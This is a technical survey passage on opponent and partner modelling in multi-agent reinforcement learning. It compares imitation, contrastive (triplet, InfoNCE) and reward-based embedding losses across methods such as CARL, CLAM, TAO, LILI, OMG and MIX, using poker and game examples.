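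A decoder that predicts only actions avoids the problem of units, but it still weights habits by how often they show. Suppose two wrestlers differ in which way they circle, which shows on 400 of the 500 steps in a match, and in how they react to a grab, which shows on 5. If encoding either difference reduces the loss by 0.193 nats on each step where it shows, as in the betting example, then encoding the circling reduces it by 77 nats per match and encoding the reaction to a grab by about 1. An embedding too small to hold both will keep the circling, even if the reaction to a grab decides every match. The loss doesn't include the ego agent's rewards, so it doesn't account for which habit matters more to the outcome.

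## Learning embeddings by telling agents apart

Suppose the two wrestlers circle alike and differ only in how they react to a grab. This difference rarely shows, so it has little effect on an imitation loss, and an encoder trained on that loss may not record it. If the encoder is instead trained to give the two wrestlers different embeddings, it can succeed only by recording this difference, because nothing else separates them.

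Jing and colleagues use a similar pair of opponents in a small soccer game. Both are scripted to run straight for the ball when they don't have it. When they have it, one heads for the goal and the other runs away from the ego agent. An imitation loss can't distinguish them on the steps before they win the ball, so Jing and colleagues add a second loss that keeps the embeddings of similar opponents apart.

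The setting also suits learning to tell agents apart, because the ego agent faces one of $K$ fixed policies and its best response depends only on which one. If it knows the index $k$, it can play the response it learned for policy $k$ without predicting the other agent's actions. In the rock-paper-scissors example, one bit is enough. A decoder that imitates a RoboSumo wrestler has to predict eight joint torques at every step, and many of those presumably just keep the robot upright. An encoder that only has to tell wrestlers apart can ignore those torques.

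An encoder trained only by imitation can also give two games played by the same agent distant embeddings, because the decoder can learn to map both to the same behaviour. The ego policy would then have to learn the same response twice. A loss that pulls the two embeddings together avoids this.

### The triplet loss

Grover and colleagues train the encoder on three episodes at a time. The reference and the positive episode come from one agent, and the negative episode comes from another. If $r$, $p$ and $n$ are the three embeddings, the loss is

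$$d = \big(1 + \exp(\|r-n\| - \|r-p\|)\big)^{-2}.$$

Without the square, this is the probability that a softmax over the two distances picks the negative episode as the match for the reference.

| Distance to positive | Distance to negative | Probability of the wrong pick | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.776 |

The loss depends only on the difference between the two distances, so distances of 11 and 13 give the same loss as 1 and 3. Training has the strongest effect on triplets where the negative is closer than the positive by about 0.7. It has less effect on triplets that the encoder already gets right or gets badly wrong.

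The more common version of the loss has a margin. *Deep Metric Learning for Computer Vision* (2023) explains that this loss drops to zero once the negative is farther away than the positive by more than the margin, which someone has to choose for each data set. Grover and colleagues' version has no margin and never quite reaches zero, so an encoder can lower the loss without learning anything new. If it already places the positive closer than the negative, it can double the length of every embedding. Distances of 1 to the positive and 3 to the negative then become 2 and 6, and the loss falls from 0.014 to 0.0003.

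### InfoNCE

A triplet offers a choice between two episodes. InfoNCE extends the choice to a whole batch of $N$ pairs. Let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the embeddings of the two members of pair $i$. Given $u_i$, the encoder has to make $v_i$ stand out from the other candidates:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(u_i, v_i)/\delta\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\text{sim}(u_i, v_k)/\delta\big)}$$

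The similarity is often the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1. The fraction is the probability that a softmax assigns to the correct match. If all $N$ candidates are equally similar, the loss is $\ln N$.

The temperature $\delta$ controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. For example, if the right match in a batch of three has similarity 0.9 and the other two have 0.5 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 gives the right match a probability of 0.47. The loss is then 0.75, not far below the 1.10 from guessing uniformly. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. A low temperature therefore concentrates training on the few wrong candidates that are almost as similar as the right one.

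NT-Xent is a close variant that compares each embedding with every other embedding in the batch. With two embeddings for each of $N$ agents, each embedding has one match among $2N-1$ candidates. Wang and colleagues use it with batches of 16 poker players and two games per player, which gives 31 candidates. Assigning them equal probability gives a loss of $\ln 31 \approx 3.43$.

With cosine similarity, an encoder can't lower the loss by scaling up its vectors, but it also can't store information in their length. Wang and colleagues suspect that this restriction makes the embeddings less useful for predicting winnings.

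### What the choice of pairs makes the embedding ignore

The formula doesn't specify what counts as a pair, and that choice largely determines what the encoder learns. A detail helps the encoder find the match if both members of the pair share it and the other candidates don't. Encoding a detail that differs between the two members only makes them look less alike. If a pair consists of two poker games by the same player, the cards differ but the bluffing rate stays about the same, so the encoder matches them best by encoding the bluffing rate and ignoring the cards.

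*Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) uses this effect deliberately. It pairs what a teacher agent and a student agent observe at the same moment, so the resulting embedding keeps only the information available to both.

Three methods for modelling other agents use quite different pairs. Papoudakis and colleagues built the third, CARL (Contrastive Agent Representation Learning), as a comparison for LIAM.

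| Method | Positive pair | Negatives | What the pair has in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two games of one agent against different opponents | Games of other agents | The agent's policy |
| CLAM (Ma and colleagues) | Two windows from the ego agent's record of one episode | Windows from all other episodes | Whatever lasts through the episode |
| CARL (Papoudakis and colleagues) | The ego agent's and the modelled agent's records of one episode | The modelled agent's records of other episodes | Whatever one can infer from both records |

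The pairs used by Wang and colleagues come closest to the idea of a policy embedding. Each pair contains two trajectories of the same agent, and each trajectory consists of the agent's observations, actions and rewards in a game against an opponent drawn at random from the population. The opponents differ within a pair, so describing the opponent doesn't help the encoder match the two trajectories. Each batch contains 16 different agents, so an agent's own games never appear among its negatives. The method requires knowing which games belong to the same agent and having that agent's own record of them.

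CLAM needs neither. Ma and colleagues take a batch of episodes from the ego agent's stored experience and cut two random windows out of each. They replace some of the steps in one window with zeros and leave the other intact. This masking resembles the situation early in an episode, when the encoder has little information. The encoder is a transformer whose output vectors go through a second attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each step. It trains alongside the ego policy.

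CARL has two recurrent encoders. One reads the ego agent's observations and actions and produces $z^{1}_t$ at each step, and the other reads the modelled agent's and produces $z^{-1}_t$. For episode $m$ in a batch of $M$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CARL}} = -\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z_t^{1,m}, z_t^{-1,m})/\delta\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}\exp\big(\cos(z_t^{1,m}, z_t^{-1,j})/\delta\big)}.$$

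CARL trains the ego agent's embedding at each step to match the modelled agent's embedding from the same episode more closely than those from other episodes at that step. During play, the ego agent uses only its own encoder. CARL therefore needs the same data as LIAM, but it has no decoder.

### How far an agent's identity goes

Grover and colleagues trained on 15 wrestlers in their test of strong generalisation. Naming one of 15 agents takes at most $\log_2 15 = 3.9$ bits, whereas the embedding has 100 numbers. An encoder can get close to the minimum triplet loss by giving each wrestler its own well-separated point, regardless of which wrestlers are neighbours, so the loss does not reward encoding more than the 3.9 bits. Doubling the number of agents adds only one bit, and even the 500 players in the training data of Wang and colleagues come to only 9 bits.

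This limit matters less if the ego agent will meet only the 15 wrestlers it trained with, because an opponent's identity is then all the agent could use about its policy. The conditional imitation loss has the same limit.

The two losses differ in how they handle new agents. Besides the two soccer players above, Jing and colleagues have another player, which the ego agent meets only after training. It guards its goal when it doesn't have the ball and heads for the other goal when it does. It attacks the same way as the first player. Training a decoder to predict actions favors representing "attacks with the ball" as a separate property, because the decoder can then use that property for every player that has it. The triplet loss doesn't favor this, so an encoder trained with it could give the new player any embedding, even one far from all the others.

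Papoudakis and colleagues also compared LIAM with CBAM (Classification-Based Agent Modelling), a simple form of identification. A recurrent network reads the ego agent's observations and actions and learns to identify the partner's policy, and the ego policy receives its prediction. In double speaker-listener with ten partners, CBAM's returns were nearly as high as LIAM's. When they combined ten ways of sending messages with ten ways of moving to make 100 partners, LIAM's lead grew considerably. An ego agent that recognised messaging and movement separately would have 20 behaviours to learn, but with only a label for each partner it has 100, and the labels don't show which partners send the same messages.

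In the predator-prey and foraging games, CBAM had trouble even with ten policies, because the classifier could not tell them apart. Identification only helps if the ego agent's record contains enough evidence to distinguish the other agents' policies.

Distances in the embedding space will tend to reflect how easily one agent could be mistaken for another, even though the triplet loss doesn't directly reward this. An encoder works from one episode, and similar agents produce similar episodes. If two wrestlers fight almost alike, the encoder will often confuse them, and it can't place them far apart without also separating games of the same wrestler. Grover and colleagues' encoder also averages features of individual steps, so a new agent whose steps resemble those of a known one will get a similar embedding. Both effects come from the encoder and the data, and they preserve differences in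 visible behavior better than differences in the best response to each agent.

Another response is to change which agents count as the same. *PACT* (2025) describes a method for teamwork with unfamiliar partners in which positive pairs share a "coordination phenotype", a label for the extra rewards that shaped an agent's training. Several agents can have the same phenotype, so the embedding can ignore differences between them. The method still requires someone to know which differences matter before training starts.

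Wang and colleagues found that their embeddings were good for recognising opponents but of little help in choosing a counter-strategy. They therefore propose treating two agents as a positive pair if their payoffs rise and fall together across opponents, whether or not they play alike. Two wrestlers who circle differently but lose to the same defence could then share an embedding. Wang and colleagues have not yet trained an encoder this way.

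### Two games of one policy as negatives

A different problem with CLAM's loss is that it counts every other episode in the batch as a negative, including those with the same policy. Ma and colleagues use ten policies in each environment, so in a batch of 64 episodes, for example, about six of the other 63 would involve the same policy as the first. The encoder would reduce the loss by pushing the embeddings of those six away from the first episode's.

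An encoder that captured the policy perfectly and nothing else could rule out every episode with a different policy. The right match would still tie with about six other episodes that share the policy, so the loss would stay near 1.9 nats, compared with $\ln 64 \approx 4.2$ for random guessing. To reduce the loss further, the encoder has to record what distinguishes episodes with the same policy, such as where the obstacles were. It could even use the ego agent's skill, because stored episodes come from different stages of its training.

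Ma and colleagues' results show some sign of this. They report the intra-inter cluster ratio, which is the average distance between embeddings of the same policy divided by the average distance between embeddings of different policies. In predator-prey the ratio was 0.89 after 10 steps and 0.74 after 50. Even after 50 steps, then, embeddings from two episodes with the same policy were on average about three quarters as far apart as embeddings from two episodes with different policies. This may partly reflect how little the ego agent can observe.

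Still, a ratio below 1 means that CLAM does group episodes by policy, although its loss doesn't explicitly require this. The windows probably help. Two windows from different parts of an episode rarely show the agents in the same places, so the encoder has to rely on what stays the same throughout the episode, including the modelled agent's policy. Masking removes further momentary detail. When Ma and colleagues left out the masking, a classifier identified the right policy from the embeddings less than 40 per cent of the time within the first 10 steps, compared with 60 per cent for the full method. The cluster ratio, however, shows no benefit from masking at 10 steps (0.89 either way) and only a modest one at 50 (0.74 with masking, 0.79 without).

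Ma and colleagues also point to two policies whose embeddings overlapped and which, on inspection, had similar features. They take this as evidence that CLAM places policies by similarity rather than just giving each one an arbitrary label. However, this is only one pair out of 45, and they judged the policies similar after noticing the overlap.

If same-policy negatives do cause trouble, clustering could remove most of them. *R3DM* (2025) describes a method for finding roles within a team of learning agents. It periodically clusters embeddings of the agents' histories, then takes positives from the same cluster and negatives from the others. Applied to CLAM, this would keep most episodes with the same policy from being used as each other's negatives. The clusters come from learned embeddings, though, so if the encoder at first groups episodes by the position of the obstacles, the loss will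 reinforce that grouping.

A simpler remedy is to record who is playing. Even if a laboratory can't record what a human partner sees, it usually knows which person took part in each session, so it can treat two sessions with the same person as a positive pair.

CLAM also passes the embedding through a small extra network, the projection head, and computes its loss on the output. The ego policy receives the embedding from before the projection. The projection head can discard information that doesn't help with matching, while the embedding keeps it. This reduces the effect of a poor choice of pairs, but it doesn't train the encoder to store anything more.

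### Matching records by position

CARL's pairs make the encoder's task too easy. In level-based foraging, when the ego agent can see its partner, its observation shows which cell the partner is in, and so does the partner's own observation. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that this alone is enough to match the two records. The grid has 400 cells, so if a batch has ten episodes and the partners stand in random cells, the chance that any of the other nine is in the same cell is about 2 per cent. An encoder that represented the partner's position but nothing about its behaviour would therefore find nearly every match on steps when the partner is in view.

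The shortcut is even clearer in double speaker-listener, where each agent observes the other's relative position. The environment places both agents at random, so the two records match at step 0, before either agent acts. The embedding then repeats information the ego policy already has in its observation.

LIAM's decoder doesn't allow this, because getting the position right lowers only part of its loss. Papoudakis and colleagues say this is why CARL earned lower returns than LIAM. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether CARL's embeddings contain anything beyond positions.

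One could change the pairs so that the encoder can no longer match them by position. If the modelled agent's record came from a different episode with the same policy, the two records would share the policy and almost nothing else. This would bring CARL close to the approach of Wang and colleagues, and it would also require knowing which episodes share a policy. Alternatively, one could draw harder negatives from episodes in which the partner stands in the same cell but follows another policy. The encoder would then have to use the partner's behaviour to find the match.

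CARL avoids the difficulty of reconstructing images, and Papoudakis and colleagues suggest using it when observations are images. Their comparison could not test this advantage because the observations in its games are short lists of numbers.

### The hybrid loss

Grover and colleagues argue that imitation and identification complement each other, and add them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hyb}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j \neq i} \mathbb{E}\big[d(e_+, e_-, e_*)\big]$$

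Here $e_*$ and $e_+$ are the reference and positive episodes of agent $i$, $e_-$ is an episode of agent $j$, and $\lambda$ weights the triplet loss. Their Algorithm 1 trains the two networks as follows.

1. Pick agent $i$, and draw a positive episode and a different reference episode from its recordings.
2. Embed the reference episode, and compute how well the decoder predicts the actions in the positive episode with that embedding.
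3. Pick another agent $j$, draw a negative episode from its recordings, and compute the triplet loss from the three embeddings.
4. Add $\lambda$ times the triplet loss to the imitation loss, and adjust the encoder and the decoder to lower the sum.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other agent $j$, then move on to the next agent $i$.

The same reference embedding guides the decoder and has to lie close to the embeddings of the agent's other games. With 15 agents, one pass makes $15 \times 14 = 210$ adjustments.

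The algorithm and the formula give the triplet loss different weights. In the formula, each agent contributes one imitation term and 14 triplet terms. The algorithm adds the imitation loss again for each of the 14 other agents, so the triplet loss has a fourteenth of the weight relative to imitation that it has in the formula. Grover and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by trying 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 on held-out games, so the mismatch may not have hurt their results. But using a value of $\lambda$ from one version in the other changes the balance between the two losses.

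The relative size of the two losses also matters. The formula sums the imitation loss over all the steps of an episode, up to 500 in RoboSumo, whereas a triplet loss never exceeds 1. Over 500 of the betting decisions from the previous section, learning which player is betting lowers the imitation loss by about 97 nats. With $\lambda = 0.5$, going from equal distances to perfect separation lowers the weighted triplet loss used in one adjustment by only 0.125. On this scale the triplet loss can do little more than determine what the imitation loss leaves undetermined, such as whether two games of one agent get the same vector. Averaging the imitation loss over the steps of a 500-step episode, instead of summing it, would give the triplet loss 500 times as much relative weight.

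The combined loss doesn't rule out memorisation, because an encoder could give each training agent an arbitrary vector and still keep the agents well separated. Among less extreme solutions, the loss favours those that give similar agents similar embeddings, since these make the decoder's task easier, and the triplet term keeps the embeddings of each agent's games close together.

The triplet loss trains embeddings to separate agents, so how well the agents separate is a fair test of it. In RoboSumo it did slightly worse than imitation alone. Among wrestlers from outside the training population, the cluster ratio (lower is better) was 0.27 with the triplet loss, 0.23 with imitation and 0.21 with the hybrid. In the communication game the triplet loss did best, with a ratio of 0.82 for new listeners, compared with 0.86 for imitation and 0.85 for the hybrid. Predicting actions alone evidently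 separates agents quite well when their movements are as rich as a wrestler's.

### Action prediction with InfoNCE

Jing and colleagues keep the conditional imitation loss but replace the triplet loss with a form of InfoNCE that uses the opponents' identities. Their method, TAO (Transformer Against Opponent), learns from recorded games. A transformer reads the opponent's actions, rewards and observations, and the embedding for both losses is the average of its outputs over the episode. For a batch of $B$ episodes, the second loss is

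$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} \frac{1}{|E_i|-1}\sum_{j \in E_i,\, j \neq i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\delta)}{\sum_{l \neq i}\exp(z_i \cdot z_l/\delta)},$$

where $E_i$ is the set of episodes in the batch with the same opponent policy as episode $i$, including $i$ itself. Every other episode in $E_i$ is a positive, so the loss has no same-policy negatives of the kind that CLAM has.

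The batch has 128 episodes and the recordings cover five opponent policies, so each episode has about 25 positives if the policies are equally common. All of these positives appear in the denominator, so the loss per episode cannot fall below $\ln 25$, or about 3.2 nats. Guessing gives a loss of $\ln 127$, or about 4.8 nats. The difference of 1.6 nats is about $\ln 5$, the information needed to identify one of five policies. Encoding the details of each episode as well would only raise the loss, because the loss is lowest when all 25 positives are equally similar.

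The full embedding loss is $\alpha\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} + \lambda\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}}$ is the imitation loss. Jing and colleagues set both weights to 1 and the temperature to 0.1. The two terms are much more evenly balanced than in the hybrid of Grover and colleagues. As the formula is written, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ sums over 128 episodes, and separating the five policies lowers it by about 206 nats. Knowing the opponent can lower the imitation loss by at most 161 nats, because episodes last at most 100 steps with five possible actions at each step.

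Jing and colleagues also trained TAO with one part of the loss removed at a time, and the full loss gave the best returns. Removing the separating part nearly always lowered returns more than removing the imitation part. They suggest that an ego agent needs to tell its opponents apart more than it needs to simulate them. The pattern also broadly held for opponents from outside the training data, for which the argument about the goal-guarding player would imply the opposite.

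There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. Having only five distinct opponents favours identification, because a label of 2.3 bits is enough to distinguish them all. Jing and colleagues also train the encoder further after this stage, together with the ego policy, to reproduce good responses to each opponent. That could add much of what an encoder had failed to learn without the imitation loss.

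## Learning embeddings from the ego agent's own rewards

An embedding trained to reproduce or identify an opponent can use most of its capacity for details that don't affect the ego agent's return. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) argued against keeping such details eleven years before Grover and colleagues' paper. In its example, a teacher who wants to keep order benefits from knowing which students dislike each other. If she is planning a picnic, it also helps to know who prefers pizza to hamburgers. Knowing the students' taste in music would hardly improve any of her decisions.

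Pynadath and Marsella propose three rules for merging candidate models of another agent. The first merges models that lead to the same behaviour. In their simulation of a school bully who has to anticipate a teacher's punishments, this rule reduced 66 candidate teachers to four or five. The second merges two models if the ego agent loses nothing by acting on one when the other is true, even if the two predict different behaviour. The third also allows losses below a chosen threshold. A reconstruction loss roughly follows the first rule. If only the ego agent's return matters, the second rule is the right one, and a small embedding shouldn't hold anything it would discard.

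Results from Petran and Edelkamp fit this view. Their ego agent competes for food and receives a prediction of where its opponent is heading. On a map with scattered food, the prediction gained the agent 0.4 to 0.6 extra items per game against the training opponent, in the settings where an agent without it also trained well. On a map with densely placed food, the gain was at most 0.23, because an agent that loses one item has another nearby. Against an opponent that tracked the ego agent, the gain on the scattered map was close to zero. These figures are rough because each setting had three training runs, but they suggest that the benefit of the same kind of prediction can vary widely with the map and the opponent.

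The ego agent always has its own rewards, so a method that learns embeddings from them alone doesn't need the other agent's observations or actions, even during training.

### A harmless habit and an exploitable one

In Kuhn poker, one can calculate what information about the other player's policy each loss would keep in the embedding. Each player puts in one chip and is dealt one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player, here the ego agent, bets another chip or passes. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a pass, the second player can also pass or can bet, in which case the ego agent calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

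Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, leave out moves that are never better than an alternative. Two numbers then describe the second player: $\eta$, how often it bluffs by betting a jack after a pass, and $\xi$, how often it calls a bet with a queen. Three numbers describe the ego agent: how often it bets a jack ($\alpha$), calls with a queen ($\beta$) and bets a king ($\gamma$). From their game tree, the ego agent's average winnings per hand work out as

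$$\tfrac{1}{6}\big[\alpha(1-3\xi) + \beta(3\eta-1) + \gamma(\xi-\eta) - \eta\big].$$

The ego agent should therefore bluff with a jack if $\xi$ is below one third, call with a queen if $\eta$ is above one third, and bet a king if $\xi$ is greater than $\eta$. These three comparisons divide all possible opponents into six regions. Hoehn and colleagues note that the ego agent only has to identify the opponent's region, because one fixed strategy is best against every opponent in it.

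Suppose the second player also taps the table with the left or right hand at each move, which has no effect on the game. Ann, Ben and Cal all call with a queen 60 per cent of the time. Ann and Ben bluff with 20 per cent of their jacks, and Cal with 50 per cent. Ann and Cal always tap with the left hand, and Ben always taps with the right. Ann and Ben therefore differ only in how they tap, but the ego agent can exploit the difference between Ann and Cal by folding a queen when Ann bets and calling with it when Cal bets.

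| | Ann or Ben? | Ann or Cal? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the action-prediction loss (nats per hand) | 0.693 | 0.008 |
| Does an identification loss separate them? | Yes | Yes |
| Information about the ego agent's reward (nats per hand) | 0 | 0.003 |
| Gain in winnings from telling them apart (chips per hand) | 0 | 0.033 |

The figures assume that the two opponents in each pair are equally common and, in the Ann-or-Cal column, that the ego agent passes with jacks, bets kings and, until it can tell the opponents apart, calls with queens. A chance to bluff then comes up in one hand in six, whereas tapping happens in every hand. An action-prediction loss gives the tapping more than 80 times as much weight as the bluffing. An identification loss uses both differences to separate the players. A loss based on rewards gives the tapping no weight and keeps only the bluffing. Using that difference,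 the ego agent wins 0.025 chips per hand against a mix of Ann and Cal instead of losing 0.008. However, the rewards provide only a faint learning signal.

### LILI: predicting the next episode's experience

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, apply the idea to an opponent that changes between episodes. Their method, LILI (Learning and Influencing Latent Intent), assumes that the opponent keeps one strategy throughout an episode and then picks the next according to what just happened. The encoder reads the ego agent's states, actions and rewards from episode $i-1$ and outputs eight numbers, $z^i$, to represent the strategy in episode $i$. Encoder and decoder together maximise

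$$\sum_{i=2}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H} \log p\big(s^i_{t+1}, r^i_t \mid s^i_t, a^i_t, z^i\big).$$

The decoder predicts the ego agent's next state and reward from the agent's current state and action. It doesn't predict what the opponent does, so the embedding only needs to describe how the opponent affects the ego agent's states and rewards. The encoder also learns from the loss of the critic, the network that estimates the ego agent's future return.

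In one test game, the ego agent chases a target it can't see. The target doesn't affect how the ego agent moves, so the only evidence of the target's location is the reward, which depends on the distance between them. After each episode, the target moves a step clockwise around a circle if the ego agent finished inside the circle, and a step anticlockwise if it finished outside. LILI, whose policy maximises reward over many episodes, learned this rule and finished inside or outside the circle to keep the target near the ego agent's starting point. A version that maximised only the current episode's reward caught the target wherever it went, but had to travel farther.

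Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the ego agent had last blocked. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with no embedding learned to defend one half of the table and blocked 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91 per cent. Against a human expert, the version of LILI that ignores later episodes blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for the ordinary agent. The full version was too brittle to play against people because it had learned to block with the edge of its paddle, which failed when the human's shots were imperfect.

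These results show that the ego agent's own experience can be enough to anticipate an opponent that follows a simple rule. The comparison didn't test whether this experience is a better training target than the opponent's actions, because none of the methods predicted those actions.

### OMG: predicting future states that matter

Yu, Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*, object that predicting the next action is short-sighted. An opponent walking from (0, 0) to (2, 2) on a grid can take six four-step routes. The route is hard to predict and usually unimportant. The ego agent can predict the destination more easily and use it to decide which food to leave alone. Different opponents may also take different routes to the same destination.

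OMG (Opponent Modeling based on subGoals) trains the embedding to match an encoding of a future state. The ego agent's rewards influence which state is chosen. After an episode, OMG selects one of the $H$ states after each step, using the ego agent's value function, which estimates its future return. It selects the state with the highest value in cooperative games and the one with the lowest value in general-sum games, to prepare the ego agent for the worst case. An inference network learns to predict the selected state from the history up to that step, which includes the opponent's actions.

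Early in training these predictions are poor, so OMG at first mostly gives the policy the state selected in hindsight and gradually replaces it with the prediction. In a foraging game, this led to faster and better learning than using either one throughout. Petran and Edelkamp trained their opponent model in advance because of the same difficulty.

In foraging, OMG scored about the same as LIAM but needed fewer steps, and in a predator-prey game it scored higher. Yu and colleagues found that looking an intermediate number of steps ahead worked better than looking ten steps ahead or just one, which amounts to another form of action prediction. Choosing the future state by value also worked better than choosing it at random.

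The predictions were not very accurate. Even at the end of training, the opponent later passed through the predicted state less than a fifth of the time. Yu and colleagues point out that the ego agent's response to a prediction can change where the opponent goes. Still, with a hit rate this low, OMG's results probably don't come from knowing the opponent's exact destination. A rough indication of which future states are good or bad for the ego agent may be enough.

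### MIX: four encoders and a gate

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues built MIX (Mixer of Intention eXperts) from four recurrent encoders, all of which read only the ego agent's observations and previous actions. Each has its own decoder and its own target:

- the opponents' next actions;
- the opponents' current observations;
- the joint observations of all agents one or two steps later;
- the sum of the ego agent's rewards over the next $H$ steps, with $H$ between 2 and 10 depending on the game.

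The first three encoders minimise a squared error. The reward encoder is trained with InfoNCE to identify, from the embedding at one moment, which of the reward sums in the batch followed that moment. Many of those sums may be equal, but this does less harm than the same-policy negatives in CLAM, because equal sums are identical candidates and recording more detail about the episode can't help the encoder tell them apart. Only the first three targets require the opponents' data during training.

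The encoders share no parameters, so their losses don't need weights to balance them. A gate combines their outputs instead. MIX first projects each embedding to a vector $e^k$ of a common length. The gate reads all four vectors and outputs a weight vector $w^k$ for each, and the ego policy receives

$$z^{\text{MIX}} = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w^k \odot e^k.$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes elementwise multiplication. The four weights sum to 1 at each position in the vector, so one position can draw mostly on predicted rewards and another on predicted actions. The policy's loss trains the gate and the projections, but its gradient does not reach the encoders. The ego agent's rewards therefore affect the embedding both as the target of one encoder and, through the policy's loss, as the training signal for the gate.

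### What the proposition on value uncertainty proves

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues justify the reward encoder by proving an upper bound on the ego agent's uncertainty about its return, given its observation and the embedding. The bound is the uncertainty about the next $H$ rewards, minus the information the embedding carries about them, plus a constant for all later rewards. An embedding that carries more information about the next $H$ rewards therefore lowers the bound.

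Lowering the upper bound doesn't guarantee less uncertainty, because the actual value may already be well below it. The constant can also be large. In the predator-prey game, the reward encoder covers only the next five steps of a 100-step episode, and learning about those steps doesn't reduce the constant. The proof also drops the ego agent's observation from the bound. An embedding that merely repeated the observation would therefore lower the bound if the observation helps predict rewards, but it would give the ego agent no new information.

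The proposition also isn't specifically about the opponent, and it doesn't address whether the agent chooses better actions. For example, a poker player who is certain to lose has no uncertainty about the return but also has no better move. The proof also assumes that rewards take discrete values, as they do in all four test games.

### Results against opponents seen in training

Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, MeLIBA, OMG and an agent without an opponent model, all trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm. In Kuhn poker, MIX and LIAM did best. In predator-prey, where the ego agent is prey that scores when exactly one predator touches it and loses points when several do, MIX mostly outperformed the other methods. OMG matched MIX in level-based foraging when the opponents were similar to one another, but in a version of predator-prey where the ego agent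 can't see distant predators, it did worse than the agent without an opponent model. In both games, the differences between methods generally grew as the opponents became more diverse.

MIX also led clearly, on average over 20 training runs, in a football game against six opponents. But these opponents all follow the same built-in program at one difficulty setting, so MIX's advantage there can't come from adapting to different opponents. Memory and network size don't explain it either, because MIX also beat a variant with one recurrent encoder of the same total size, trained on all four targets. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues think the targets interfere with each other when they share a network. If so, the football result mainly supports MIX as a way of learning useful features.

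They also trained policies that used the output of just one encoder.

| Game | Steps of reward predicted | Encoders that did well alone | MIX compared with the best of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 2 | Opponent's observations, future states | Slightly worse |
| Predator-prey | 5 | Future rewards | About equal |
| Level-based foraging | 2 | Future rewards | Better |
| Football | 10 | Opponents' actions | Better |

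Every encoder did poorly on its own in at least one game. The reward encoder struggled in Kuhn poker, where the opponent's observation contains the hidden card, the information most useful to the ego agent, while the reward signal is weak, as the example of Ann and Cal shows.

The gate's choices broadly agree with these results. To measure each encoder's importance, Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues multiplied its output by the gradient, which shows how strongly a small change in that output would affect the result. Each encoder generally accounted for 10 to 45 per cent of the total. The reward encoder ranked first in two of the four games, while in Kuhn poker importance shifted towards the encoders for observations and future states. This measure describes what the trained network responds to, so the policies with a single encoder are better evidence of how useful each target is.

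Two further comparisons each covered a single setting. In foraging, the gate did better than joining the four embeddings or selecting one encoder at each step. In predator-prey, training the reward encoder with squared error gave noticeably lower returns than training it with InfoNCE. Predicting each of the next few rewards separately, instead of their sum, made little difference.

We can be more confident that MIX leads than in the size of its lead. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tuned the shared learning algorithm on the agent without an opponent model, and they acknowledge that tuning it for each method could change the margins.

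### Sparse rewards and a moving target

Rewards may be too rare to train an encoder well. MIX's foraging game has five items of food, and the reward encoder predicts rewards over the next two steps, so its target can be nonzero on at most ten steps of a full 50-step episode. The reward encoder still did better in this game than any of the other three encoders used alone, so sparse rewards are not always an obstacle.

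Noise can be a bigger problem. If the ego agent always calls with a queen, its average winnings against Ann and Cal differ by 0.05 chips per hand, while the result of a single hand typically varies by about 1.4. An agent that tracked only its winnings would need around 800 hands before the difference was as large as the standard error. Hoehn and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real learners. One estimated $\eta$ and $\xi$ from the opponent's play, and the other scored seven fixed strategies by their winnings. Against a typical opponent, the first came close to the best possible winnings after about 200 hands, and the second had not done so after 900. Learning from winnings was the worst approach against five of the six opponents. The comparison somewhat favours the first learner, because it was built around the fact that two numbers describe every opponent.

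The other difficulty is that rewards depend on the ego agent's own policy, so the target changes as it learns. This can be manageable, since a critic also predicts returns under the current policy and has to be updated as the policy improves. But the current policy's returns may hide the difference between opponents that the ego agent should learn to exploit. Suppose the ego agent calls with two thirds of its queens and always bets its kings. With $\beta = 2/3$ and $\gamma = 1$, $\eta$ cancels out of the formula, so the ego agent's average winnings against Ann and Cal are the same. An encoder trained to predict average winnings would get no training signal to separate them, although the best responses to them differ.

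The winnings still vary more against Cal, whose extra bluffs replace some wins of one chip with wins of two and losses of one. InfoNCE can train the model to detect this difference in spread, whereas squared error only trains it to predict the average. This may be part of why InfoNCE does better in predator-prey, but Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues did not test this explanation.

LILI's decoder suffers less from this problem because it also receives the ego agent's state and action. When the ego agent has passed with a queen and the opponent bets, folding always loses one chip. Calling loses an average of 1.33 chips against Ann and 0.67 against Cal, no matter how often the ego agent calls. To predict the reward for calling, the decoder therefore needs information about which opponent is betting. It can learn this difference only if the ego agent sometimes calls, so the ego agent's policy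 still matters. Hoehn and colleagues found that among strategies with the same guaranteed average payoff, some reveal opponents faster than others, particularly those that usually bet a king.

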